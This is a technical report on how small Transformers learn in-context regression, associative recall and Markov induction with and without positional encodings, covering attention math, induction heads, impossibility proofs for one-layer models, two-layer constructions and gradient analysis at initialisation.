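# Which tasks small Transformers learn without positional or other built-in priors, and how those tasks differ from retrieval

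## The tasks, the built-in priors and what it means to remove a component

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, such as the word pieces of a text, by moving information between them over several layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and today's large language models are based on it. Attention, the operation that moves the information, compares tokens by their content, regardless of their place in the sequence. Word order matters in language, so designers usually add a positional encoding, an explicit signal of each token's position.

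Much of the detailed evidence about this positional signal comes from very small Transformers, some with only tens of thousands of parameters, trained on artificial tasks. Each prompt contains a few worked examples of a newly sampled rule, followed by a new case. Solving the new case from the examples, without changing the network's weights, is called in-context learning (ICL). Small Transformers can learn some of these tasks without positional encoding, and the standard example is predicting the output of a linear function. Under the same conditions, they often, but not always, fail at tasks that mainly require finding an item in the prompt and copying it. This difference matters when researchers claim that a component can be removed from a trained network without hurting performance, because a positional signal may be unnecessary for one task and essential for another, even in networks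 of the same design.

### One attention head

Each token $t$ enters a layer as a vector $h_t$. An attention head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K h_t, \qquad v_t = W_V h_t .$$

To update token $t$, the head scores every token $i$ by the match between $t$'s query and $i$'s key. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

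$$s_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_i a_{t,i}\, v_i .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspect that large dot products make the softmax's gradients nearly vanish, which stalls learning.

If three tokens have scores of 3, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the head nearly copies the first token's value. If the scores are equal, the head averages all three values. A single head can therefore select one token or average several, depending on how much its scores differ.

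Another learned matrix maps each head's output back to the size of $h_t$, and the layer adds the results to $h_t$. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Only attention carries information from one token to another, and a head in the second layer can use the first layer's output.

Language models predict the next token, so they must not use later ones. The causal mask enforces this by setting $s_{t,i}$ to minus infinity whenever $i$ comes after $t$, which makes the weight exactly zero.

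### How position enters

The token numbers $t$ and $i$ are only labels in these formulas. Without a mask, shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and changes nothing else. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, calls this property permutation equivariance. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that models with no causal mask, such as BERT, become bag-of-words models without positional encoding. They also observe that almost every encoding scheme is a different way of computing the dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$, which makes the schemes easy to compare.

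An absolute encoding adds a position vector $p_i$ to the embedding $e_i$ of the token at place $i$, before the first layer. The first-layer dot product then splits into four terms:

$$e_t^\top M e_i + e_t^\top M p_i + p_t^\top M e_i + p_t^\top M p_i, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

The last term depends only on the two positions, not on the words, so training can turn it into a rule such as "attend one step back". In the learned version, which GPT-3 uses, the vectors $p_i$ are free parameters, and the model has none for positions beyond its training length. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves instead and found that learned vectors gave nearly identical results on translation.

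A relative bias leaves the embeddings alone and adds a number to the score that depends on distance:

$$s_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{t-i} .$$

The language model T5 learns these numbers and gives all distances beyond a threshold the same one. ALiBi, a scheme with no learned parameters, subtracts a fixed penalty proportional to the distance, so every head starts out weighted toward recent tokens. With eight heads, the penalties per token of distance are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. A relative bias makes it very easy for a head to attend to the previous token, because raising the single number $b_1$ far enough makes the head do so whatever the content.

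Rotary encoding turns the query through an angle proportional to $t$ and the key through an angle proportional to $i$. The two rotations partly cancel in the dot product, which leaves

$$q_t^\top R^{(i-t)\theta} k_i ,$$

with $R^{(i-t)\theta}$ a rotation by $(i-t)\theta$. Only the distance survives. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal*, rotary encoding is now the dominant scheme in large language models.

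All of these are architectural priors, which are preferences built into the network's structure before training. They differ in strength. ALiBi imposes a particular preference, whereas a learned bias table only makes preferences about distance easy to learn. A Transformer with no positional encoding is called NoPE, and its scores are the plain dot products.

### Three tasks

In-context linear regression is the task of predicting $y$ for a new $x$ when one hidden linear function has generated all the examples. Take two-dimensional inputs and the prompt

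(1, 0) → 2, (0, 1) → 3, (2, 1) → ?

The hidden weights are $w = (2, 3)$ and the answer is 2·2 + 3·1 = 7. The number 7 does not appear in the prompt, and finding it requires both examples. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) uses a 20-dimensional version of this task, with new Gaussian weights $w$ for every prompt and inputs drawn independently of each other. The trained Transformer performed nearly as well as least squares, the optimal method for this problem.

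Once there are enough examples to pin $w$ down, least squares computes

$$\hat{w} = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i .$$

Both sums run over the examples, so reordering the examples does not change them. A cruder estimate drops the inverse and predicts $\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$. This has the form of an attention head without the softmax, with input similarities as scores and outputs as values. In the small prompt it gives 2·2 + 3·1 = 7, which is correct only because the two inputs are perpendicular and of length one. On random inputs, Garg and colleagues found that a closely related estimate did far worse than their trained network.

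Associative recall is the task of returning the value that accompanied a queried key earlier in the prompt. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, give the example

a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b → 3

They redraw the mapping from keys to values at random for each prompt, so a network cannot store it in its weights.

Markov induction is the task of predicting the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token:

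d, a, f, c, a → f

No token has a fixed role as key or value here. In the prompt above, "f" is the value for "a", and it would be the key for "c" if it appeared again. Associative recall, written as a plain sequence, is a more regular version of the same problem because the value always comes directly after its key.

Recall and induction are retrieval tasks, in which the network must locate the answer in the prompt and copy it. Experimenters usually score these tasks by accuracy and regression by mean squared error, which complicates comparison. A regression model that is roughly right gets a low error, while a recall model that spreads its attention over three candidate values may output the wrong one.

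### Two ways of writing the same prompt

An experimenter also has to decide what counts as one token. In the paired-token format, each example's input and output share a token. In the separate-token format they are two successive tokens. Angle brackets mark the token boundaries here:

| Task | Paired-token format | Separate-token format | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | ⟨(1,0), 2⟩ ⟨(0,1), 3⟩ ⟨(2,1), –⟩ | ⟨(1,0)⟩ ⟨2⟩ ⟨(0,1)⟩ ⟨3⟩ ⟨(2,1)⟩ | 7 |
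| Associative recall | ⟨a, 1⟩ ⟨b, 3⟩ ⟨c, 2⟩ ⟨b, –⟩ | ⟨a⟩ ⟨1⟩ ⟨b⟩ ⟨3⟩ ⟨c⟩ ⟨2⟩ ⟨b⟩ | 3 |

Garg and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both use separate tokens for regression, padding each $y$ with zeros to the length of an $x$.

When each input and its output share a token, order is irrelevant to both tasks. Reordering the examples leaves the answers, 7 and 3, unchanged, so a network loses nothing by ignoring order. When inputs and outputs are separate tokens, order matters because adjacency is the only sign of which output belongs to which input. Suppose a network with no information about order receives the regression prompt, with inputs (1,0) and (0,1), outputs 2 and 3, and query (2,1). The weights could be (2, 3) or (3, 2), which give answers of 7 or 8. The best guess under squared error is 7.5, which is off by only half a unit. On the recall prompt, the same network lacks the same information,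 but it can only pick one of three values and is wrong two times in three.

An experiment that compares regression on paired tokens with recall on separate tokens changes both the task and the format, so either could cause a difference in outcome.

A network can convert one format into the other. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proves that one attention layer, given separate tokens with positional encodings, can merge each input with its output. The same paper reports a two-layer attention network trained on alternating inputs and outputs. The network's performance jumped to the level of gradient descent, the iterative fitting method used as the benchmark, only after its first layer had become highly sensitive to the neighbouring token. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) gives a similar construction in which a single head copies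 each $x_i$ into the token that holds $y_i$. Both constructions use position vectors. Depth is important to whether a network can do the same merging without them.

### The induction circuit

The best-known mechanism for retrieval from separate tokens takes two steps in two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it for small Transformers that consist only of attention layers. On the prompt a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b, it works as follows.

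In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current token's representation. The representation of "3" now includes the fact that "b" came before it, the representation of "2" that "c" came before it, and so on.

In the second layer, an induction head forms its query from the final "b" and its keys from the marks. The query matches the mark on "3", so the head attends there, copies the value, and raises the probability of "3" as the next token.

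The matching step works only if an earlier layer has already marked each token with the one before it, which is why Olsson and colleagues find induction heads in two-layer models of this kind and none in one-layer models. The paired-token format doesn't need this marking because "b" and "3" already share a token, so one head can match on the key half and copy the value half. Markov induction has no natural paired format because every token belongs to two overlapping pairs. Writing those pairs into the data would supply the information that the previous-token head otherwise has to add.

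When regression inputs and outputs are separate tokens, the model must also combine each output with its input, so the marking step can serve both kinds of task. After that, retrieval needs a sharp match and a copy, while regression needs a calculation over all the examples. Position matters most directly in the marking step, because the model must attend one place back, whatever token is there. Any of the encodings above can supply the position information for this, but a NoPE model must get it another way.

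Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated random sequences, where, given A B … A, it raises the probability of B. The definition does not specify a mechanism. Usually a previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, but finding an induction head does not by itself prove that the network works this way.

### What a network without positional encoding still has

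A model "without architectural priors" still has some. A NoPE model keeps its depth, as well as its attention heads and feed-forward layers, which give it a built-in ability to compare tokens by content and pool over any number of them. It usually also keeps its causal mask, which carries information about order.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* that language models with a causal mask and no positional encoding are competitive with standard ones. They could read approximate absolute positions from the models' internal states, and they conjecture that the mask lets a model infer how many predecessors each token has. Some of this information is present before any learning. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that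 a probe could estimate positions from the internal states of a causal Transformer with random, frozen weights and random input vectors, and that its estimates improved with more Transformer layers.

In a one-layer NoPE model, the prediction at the last token of a prompt cannot depend on the order of the earlier tokens, because the mask hides none of them from that position. With a second layer, the prediction can depend on their order, because the first layer's output at the third token draws on three tokens and its output at the fifth draws on five, and the second layer can use the difference. A Transformer that is truly blind to order therefore differs greatly from a causal NoPE model with two or more layers, and an experiment on one does not establish what the other can do.

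Indifference to order is itself a prior, and for some data it is the correct one. Garg and colleagues draw their examples independently, so every ordering of a given set of examples is equally likely and the best prediction ignores the order. A network that treats paired examples as an unordered set has this symmetry from the start, while a network with position vectors must learn it, or at least learn not to let the vectors interfere. So when a NoPE model does well at regression on paired tokens, it has a built-in prior that suits the task.

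### Representing, learning and depending

Three questions about a component such as a positional encoding are easy to confuse.

A network can represent a solution without a given component if suitable weights exist, and a proof can settle whether they do. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that some setting of the weights lets the first layer of a causal model with no positional encoding (NoPE) recover absolute positions, and that later layers can then implement a relative encoding. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such weights.

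Only experiments can show whether training a realistic network finds a solution without the component, and each result holds for a particular optimiser, data set, network size and number of steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore treat this question separately from what the network can represent. After proving what NoPE models can represent, they compared the attention patterns of trained NoPE models with those of models that had explicit encodings, and found them closest to the patterns of models with T5's relative bias. A failed run is weak evidence about what the network can represent, because the run may have been too short or gradient descent may rarely reach the useful weights from a random start.

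To test whether a trained network still needs a component, an experimenter removes it and measures performance again. A network may come to rely on a positional bias even though the same architecture with different weights would do the task without one. A component may also be necessary early in training and unused by the end. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, distinguish these possibilities by multiplying a positional bias by a gate, a number from 0 to 1 that they can lower to 0 during or after training.

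A component can be removed in several ways. In an ablation, the experimenter deletes the component's contribution in a trained network, or replaces it with something uninformative such as its average, and measures the damage without further training. The experimenter can also delete the component and then continue training, or reduce its influence gradually during training. Performance can survive one of these procedures but not another, so a claim that a component is removable has to specify the procedure and the amount of retraining.

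A component can help a network learn a task without being needed afterward. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) gives an example from outside the Transformer family. It studies a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and tests an extra operation applied whenever the network reads that memory. Twelve runs trained without the operation had failed, with accuracy at chance, and none of them solved the task when the operation was switched on at test time. In 16 other runs, the operation was active from the start and faded to zero once a run had begun to succeed. Thirteen of those runs solved the task, with a mean accuracy of 99.6% after the operation was gone.

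## Proofs and constructions: what can be computed and learned without positional encodings

Whether a network can represent a solution is a matter for proof, and for a single layer without positional encoding the proof is short.

### One layer ignores the order of earlier tokens

Take a single attention layer without positional encoding and look at the last token of the prompt, token $n$. Each head's output there is

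$$o_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s(h_n,h_i)}\, W_V h_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s(h_n,h_i)}}, \qquad s(h_n,h_i)=\frac{(W_Q h_n)\cdot(W_K h_i)}{\sqrt d}.$$

The $i$-th term of each sum depends on the contents of token $i$ and of the last token, but not on the number $i$. Reordering the earlier tokens therefore only reorders the terms in each sum and leaves both totals the same. The rest of the layer uses only $h_n$ and the heads' outputs, so the prediction also stays the same. This holds with or without a causal mask, and for any number of heads, any width and any weights. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) states the same invariance.

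Now compare two recall prompts:

a 1 b 2 a → 1

a 2 b 1 a → 2

Both prompts end in "a" and have the same four tokens before it, in a different order. The layer must therefore make the same prediction for both, although the correct answers differ. If the two prompts are equally common, its accuracy is at most one half. With $K$ keys randomly paired with $K$ distinct values, the best possible accuracy is $1/K$.

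The proof does not apply to paired tokens. The sequences ⟨a, 1⟩ ⟨b, 2⟩ and ⟨a, 2⟩ ⟨b, 1⟩ contain different tokens, so a layer that ignores order can still distinguish them.

The same limit applies to other tasks. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) prove that no one-layer Transformer without positional information can fully solve a task that depends on order, such as addition. For instance, "653 + 049 =" and "650 + 349 =" contain the same tokens but have different sums, 702 and 999. Such a model can't tell the two inputs apart, however large it is. They also prove that one layer with two heads can add numbers whose length is exponential in the embedding dimension if digits of the same place value share a position label.

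Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, study an even simpler case, sequences of the form "a b c a". The three letters are distinct random tokens, and the model must repeat the first after seeing the third. They prove (Theorem 3) that a one-layer model without positional encodings cannot do this perfectly. It makes the same prediction after "a b c" as after "b a c", so its cross-entropy losses on the two (the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gives the right answers) add up to at least $2\log 2$. The best it can do is give each of the first two tokens probability 1/2.

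The theorem's other half gives weights that succeed when the model has position vectors. Each token is a one-hot vector multiplied by a large number $c$. Every entry of the first position's vector is $c^2$, and every entry of the other two is 1. As $c$ grows, the third token's score for the first grows like $c^3$, while its other scores grow at most like $c^2$. The head then attends to the first position regardless of which token is there, and the loss approaches zero.

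Order matters much less if a pairing is the same in every prompt, because a model can then store it in its weights. Wibisono and Wang prove this for a version of continuous bag of words (CBOW), an older kind of language model that predicts a word from the average of the other words' vectors. They train it on sentences of $S$ words, each containing one of $K$ fixed pairs, such as a country and its capital, among filler words. Given a prompt of $\ell$ completed pairs and one more country, the model names the right capital as long as the prompt is not too long. With a squared-error loss and a very large stock of filler words, the condition is

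$$2\ell+1 < \frac{K(S-1)^2}{(S-2)^2}.$$

For 10 pairs and sentences of 8 words, this allows up to 6 completed pairs. The model doesn't need those examples to find the answer, and too many of them make it predict a filler word instead. In associative recall, the mapping is new in every prompt, so stored pairs don't help.

### Depth and a causal mask bring the order back

In a network with neither a mask nor positional encodings, shuffling the input only shuffles each layer's outputs. The prediction at the last token therefore doesn't depend on the order of the tokens before it, no matter how many layers the network has.

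The causal mask breaks this symmetry. Wibisono and Wang show how in their Proposition 4, which follows the prompt $x_1x_2x_3$ through two layers. In the first layer, token 1 sees only itself, token 2 sees tokens 1 and 2, and token 3 sees all three. The second layer's output at token 3 therefore has the form

$$g\big(\{f_1(x_1),\ f_2(\{x_1\},x_2)\},\ f_3(\{x_1,x_2\},x_3)\big),$$

where the curly brackets mark collections whose order does not matter. Exchanging $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves $f_3$ the same but replaces the first collection with $\{f_1(x_2), f_2(\{x_2\},x_1)\}$, which is generally different.

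The proposition shows only that the output can depend on order. A small construction, worked out here rather than taken from the paper, shows that two layers are enough for "a b c a". Write the tokens as one-hot vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let both layers attend equally to every visible token. The first layer adds to each token the average of all tokens up to that point, which gives

$$2a, \qquad \tfrac12 a+\tfrac32 b, \qquad \tfrac13 a+\tfrac13 b+\tfrac43 c .$$

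The second layer averages these three vectors and gets $(17a+11b+8c)/18$. The first token has the largest coefficient because it enters more of the running averages. If the network scales this average up enough to outweigh the third token's own vector, it predicts "a". If the input is "b a c" instead, the coefficients of $a$ and $b$ swap. Both layers attend uniformly, so neither gives extra weight to particular positions. In training, Wibisono and Wang's five-layer networks without positional embeddings also did much better at this task than their one-layer ones.

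The same first layer supports associative recall (again a construction worked out here). Suppose it writes the running average of the token identities into spare coordinates, so that each token $i$ records what share of the first $i$ tokens is "a", what share is "b", and so on. Let $r_i(q)$ be the share of the queried token $q$. A second-layer head can then use the score

$$s_i = \lambda\, r_i(q) - \mu\,[\text{token } i \text{ is } q],$$

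where the square bracket is 1 if token $i$ is $q$ itself and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are large numbers. In "a 1 b 2 a", the share of "a" is 1/2 at the token "1", 1/3 at "b" and 1/4 at "2". The penalty $\mu$ rules out both copies of "a", so "1" has the highest score and the head copies it. In "a 2 b 1 a" the token "2" comes directly after "a" and wins instead.

This works because the share of $q$ jumps when $q$ appears and then falls as other tokens follow. Among tokens other than $q$, the share is always highest at one that directly follows a $q$. The head therefore also solves Markov induction, with no head attending to the previous token. On "d a f c a", it picks "f".

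So a two-layer causal NoPE model can represent retrieval from separate tokens, but it needs very sharp scores. If the key stands at place $p$, the share falls from $1/(p+1)$ at the correct token to $1/(p+2)$ at the next, a difference of

$$\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)} .$$

For the first pair in a prompt, this is 1/6. For the nineteenth pair of twenty, where $p=37$, it is 1/1482, and $\lambda$ must be in the thousands for the softmax to separate the two tokens. A relative positional bias avoids this problem because it works equally well anywhere in the prompt. Deeper NoPE models may learn better solutions, such as the one in Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof.

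### With paired tokens, regression and recall share a formula

When each $x_i$ shares a token with its $y_i$, no layer has to match them. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* gives explicit weights with which one attention head performs one step of gradient descent on the examples. The head is linear, which means it applies no softmax to the attention scores.

Gradient descent starts from some weight matrix $W_0$ and moves it in the direction that most steeply reduces the squared error on the $N$ examples. With step size $\eta$, the change is

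$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

To reproduce this, the construction sets

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix} I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplies the head's output by $\eta/N$. The query and key matrices keep only the $x$ part of a token, so the score between two tokens is $x_i\cdot x_j$. The value matrix turns each example into its current error, $W_0x_i-y_i$. Adding up the errors weighted by the scores gives exactly $-\Delta W x_j$, which the layer adds to the $y$ slot of token $j$. The query token starts with $-W_0x_{\text{query}}$ in that slot. After the layer, reversing the sign gives $(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{query}}$, the prediction after one step.

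Repeating the layer gives further steps. If $W_0$ is zero, one step reduces to the cruder estimate that drops the inverse from least squares, scaled by $\eta/N$:

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}).$$

The paper also reports that training a single linear layer on such prompts led to weights that matched the construction up to a rescaling.

The softmax in standard attention adds an extra term. For small scores $e^s\approx 1+s$, so a softmax head returns roughly the sum needed for a gradient step plus a plain average of the outputs, which a second head can subtract. In the paper's experiments, one softmax head could not match a gradient step, but two heads came much closer, and their trained weights showed this kind of cancellation.

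Now replace the inputs with keys $k_i$, the outputs with stored values $v_i$, and $x_{\text{query}}$ with a queried key $q$. With $\eta=N$, the formula becomes

$$\hat v=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i\cdot q).$$

Suppose the keys are orthonormal (each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular). If $q=k_j$, then $k_i\cdot q$ is 1 for $i=j$ and 0 for every other key, so the sum is exactly $v_j$. In the earlier prompt a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b, with the keys written as (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the query "b" gives 1·0 + 3·1 + 2·0 = 3, the correct answer.

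Associative recall on paired tokens is a special case of one-step regression, because the lookup table is a linear function of one-hot keys and one gradient step recovers it exactly. Neither task needs positional information in this format, so if a NoPE model succeeds at regression but fails at recall, the cause must be something other than the missing positional encodings.

One such reason could be the sharpness of attention. When keys are not perpendicular, every stored value contributes to the answer in proportion to its key's overlap with the query. A softmax with large scores suppresses this interference by concentrating on the best match. The same sharpness would ruin regression, because the head would copy the output of the most similar example. On paired tokens, training has to set how selective the head is, and retrieval needs a more selective head than regression does.

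### How a layer can pair separate tokens

The same formula applies once a first layer has merged separate inputs and outputs into pairs. Proposition 3 of *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* gives the weights for such a layer with positional encodings. Each token consists of its content and a one-hot vector for its position. The keys contain only the token's own position, and the queries contain the next position, so each token's score is highest for the next token. Once the scores are large enough, a softmax head attends only to that token.

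The value and output matrices then overwrite the token's own position code with the content of the next token, so a token that held $x_j$ now holds both $x_j$ and $y_j$. The layer also creates unwanted pairs of $y_j$ and the following $x_{j+1}$, and the paper suggests a second head to blank these out. In a causal model, the mask blocks attention to later tokens, so $x_j$ has to be copied into the token that holds $y_j$ instead. The experiments with separate tokens needed a softmax in the first layer, and the paper reports that training with linear attention there did not succeed.

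Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Benefits of Transformer*, study regression without positional encodings when each input and its output are in separate tokens, $(x_i,0)$ and $(0,y_i)$. One layer can compute the query's similarity to each $x_i$, but those tokens have a zero in place of the output, and the tokens that hold outputs contain no inputs to compare with the query.

Xing and colleagues make the failure precise for a linear head with many examples. In their setup, the hidden weights are $\theta_0$ or $-\theta_0$ with equal probability, and reversing their sign reverses the sign of every output $y_i$. The head's answer depends on the sums $\sum x_ix_i^\top$ and $\sum y_i^2$, which are the same in both cases, so its best prediction is zero.

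With two layers and a causal mask, they give a construction that needs no positional encoding. Its first layer is the uniform averaging used above. Each $y_i$ token picks up a small amount of $x_i$ along with all the earlier inputs, and a linear second layer compares those mixtures with the query. For $D$ examples, the prediction is approximately

$$\hat y_{\text{query}}\approx \frac{1}{\log D}\,x_{\text{query}}^\top\Big(\sum_{i}\Big(\frac1i-\frac1{2D}\Big)x_ix_i^\top\Big)\theta+\frac{\epsilon}{\log D},$$

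which approaches the correct value as $D$ grows. The term $\epsilon$ contains products of inputs with the wrong outputs, and Xing and colleagues note that it is small when $D$ is large enough.

This construction needs a very large number of examples, though. Expanding its second layer (a calculation made for this report) gives the product of input $j$ with output $k$ a coefficient of about $1/\max(j,k)$, whether or not the two belong together. With enough examples, the matching pairs still dominate, because their contributions add up while the others partly cancel. But the variance of the mismatched terms, relative to that of the signal, falls only in proportion to $d/\log D$. With $d=5$ and $D=30$, the values in Xing and colleagues' experiments, the mismatched terms vary more than the signal does. Their trained two-layer networks predicted better as the number of examples grew, so the second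 layer presumably learned something better than this construction.

### What regression keeps when the pairing is lost

A network that cannot pair inputs with outputs may still be able to compute the sum of the inputs and the sum of the outputs. This requires only averaging, which even a one-layer NoPE model can do. The derivation below, which is original to this report, shows how much these sums reveal about the hidden function.

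In one dimension without noise they reveal everything. If $y_i=wx_i$ for every example, then

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i}=w ,$$

however the examples are shuffled. Inputs 1 and 2 with outputs 3 and 6 give 9/3 = 3, the correct slope, without any knowledge of which output belongs to which input. The division only becomes delicate when the inputs nearly cancel, since small errors in a network's arithmetic then have large effects.

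In $d$ dimensions, let $S=\sum_i x_i$ and $T=\sum_i y_i=w\cdot S$. The second equation gives the component of $w$ along $S$ and says nothing about the other $d-1$ directions. If the entries of $w$ are independent standard Gaussians, the best guess for those directions is zero, so the best prediction from the two sums is

$$\hat y=\frac{T}{|S|^2}\,(S\cdot x_{\text{query}})=(w\cdot u)(u\cdot x_{\text{query}}),\qquad u=\frac{S}{|S|}.$$

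With standard Gaussian inputs too, the true output $w\cdot x_{\text{query}}$ has variance $d$. The prediction has variance 1, because each of its two factors does and they are independent. The error, which comes from the other $d-1$ directions, has variance $d-1$. The sums therefore explain

$$\frac1d$$

of the variance, and adding more examples does not change this fraction. In Garg and colleagues' 20-dimensional task it is 5%.

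The earlier two-dimensional prompt, with hidden weights (2, 3), gives $S=(1,1)$ and $T=5$. For its query (2,1), the formula predicts 7.5, the same midpoint between 7 and 8 as before. This is close to the true value of 7 only because the query points in nearly the same direction as $S$. For the query (1,−1), which is perpendicular to $S$, the formula predicts 0, but the true value is −1.

In Xing and colleagues' experiments, $d$ is 5 and the variance of $y$ is 1, so full use of the sums would reduce the squared error to 0.8. They report that the error stayed slightly below 1 in the settings that failed. They attribute this to the limited number of examples and, in networks without a mask, to leakage from later tokens. Partial use of the sums could also contribute.

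Applying the same formula to recall gives a similar loss. With $K$ orthonormal keys, $S\cdot k_j=1$ and $|S|^2=K$, so the prediction is $T/K$, the average of all the stored values. For independent values with mean zero, that average explains $1/K$ of the variance, which matches the $1/d$ of regression because $K$ one-hot keys span $K$ dimensions. Regression looks easier in low dimensions, where $1/d$ is large, and under squared error, where a partly correct prediction still reduces the error.

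An order-blind model could use more than the sums, because it also has the full unordered lists of inputs and outputs. Statisticians call learning from such lists regression with shuffled labels. With a third example added, the small prompt might have inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (2,1) and outputs 2, 3 and 7 in unknown order. If the function is linear, the output for the third input must be twice the output for the first plus the output for the second. Of the six possible assignments, only 2, 3, 7 satisfies this, so the pairing can be recovered.

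The same reasoning works for random inputs in $d$ dimensions once there are at least $d+1$ noiseless examples, because a wrong pairing almost never fits any linear function. *Linear Regression without Correspondence* (Hsu, Shi and Sun, 2017) gives an efficient algorithm that recovers the function exactly from noiseless Gaussian data. The $1/d$ figure therefore applies to the sums, and other order-blind methods can exceed it. It is still a sensible guide to small networks, because trying every pairing for $d=20$ would mean checking $21!$ of them, about $5\times10^{19}$, and the efficient algorithm uses number-theoretic methods that do not resemble a few layers of attention.

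No calculation can rule out wrong pairings in associative recall, because any assignment of values to keys is a valid table. When a one-layer NoPE model receives separate tokens, the information needed for recall is lost, whereas in regression with enough examples the necessary information is present but very hard to extract.

### How quickly training can develop positional preferences

The constructions above show that good weights exist, but not how easily gradient descent finds them. Gelberg and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about removing positional embeddings from trained language models, also analyse how fast a NoPE model can develop heads that attend more to particular positions, such as previous-token heads, at the beginning of training.

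They measure a head's preference by comparing its attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, with a chosen pattern $c_{ij}$:

$$A^c=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i}c_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij},\qquad \sum_{j\le i}c_{ij}=0 .$$

To test for a previous-token head, for instance, $c_{ij}$ can be 1 when $j$ is the token before $i$ and slightly negative elsewhere. A head that attends equally to all visible tokens scores zero on every pattern. The gradient of $A^c$ with respect to the query and key matrices measures how much a small change in the weights can move the head towards the pattern.

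Their Proposition 3.2 considers a prompt whose tokens are all identical. The value vectors in the first layer are then all the same, so any weighted average of them is that same vector. The layer's outputs are therefore identical, and the same holds at every later layer. All scores in a row are equal, so token $i$ gives each visible token a weight of $1/i$. Changing the query or key matrices doesn't affect the output, so their gradients are zero.

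This result holds for any weights, trained or not, so a NoPE model cannot count a row of identical tokens. Adding one distinctive token at the start removes this obstacle. Under uniform attention, that token's share of the average at place $i$ is $1/i$, so the model can compute each later token's position from it. Rotary encoding doesn't have this problem. Gelberg and colleagues prove that a non-trivial rotary head has positional preferences, and non-zero gradients for them, even on identical tokens.

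Real prompts contain different tokens, and Theorem 3.4 extends the argument to tokens that are nearly alike. It defines the spread of a layer's inputs as the largest distance between any token's vector and the average of a stretch of tokens that starts at the beginning of the prompt and includes that token:

$$\Delta^{(l)}=\max_{j\le i}\Big\|\frac1i\sum_{r\le i}h_r^{(l)}-h_j^{(l)}\Big\| .$$

If the first layer's spread is at most some sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, then with high probability over the random initial weights, every layer satisfies

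$$\Delta^{(l)}\le C_1\varepsilon,\qquad |A^c|\le C_2\varepsilon,\qquad \Big\|\frac{\partial A^c}{\partial W_Q}\Big\|,\ \Big\|\frac{\partial A^c}{\partial W_K}\Big\|\le C_3\varepsilon .$$

The constants do not grow with the length of the prompt.

The proof proceeds layer by layer. Similar tokens produce similar keys, so a token's scores for all the tokens it can attend to are nearly equal. The softmax turns these scores into nearly equal weights, so the head's output is close to a plain average. Averaging does not increase the spread between tokens, and with typical initial weights the rest of the layer can increase it only by a bounded factor. The next layer therefore also receives similar tokens. These factors multiply across layers, so the proof's constant grows exponentially with depth, which makes the guarantee weaker for deep networks.

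It is less clear whether ordinary prompts meet the theorem's condition. Gelberg and colleagues motivate the condition by noting that a network's embeddings start with small variance and so lie close together. But the proof also assumes that a normalisation layer has scaled every vector entering attention to length $\sqrt d$. Scaling small random vectors up to that length moves the vectors of different tokens far apart, so a prompt of varied tokens may not have a small spread.

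Their measurements do not depend on this condition. At initialisation, the gradients towards both current-token and previous-token attention were much smaller in NoPE models than in models with rotary encoding, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

The theorem bounds these quantities only at initialisation. During training, a small initial preference may grow quickly once the embeddings have moved apart. Small gradients also do not necessarily produce small steps, because optimisers of the Adam family, which Gelberg and colleagues use, rescale each gradient by its recent size. The theorem also does not cover the final performance of a NoPE model. A slow start could leave the model permanently worse or only delay its learning, and distinguishing between these requires training runs of different lengths.

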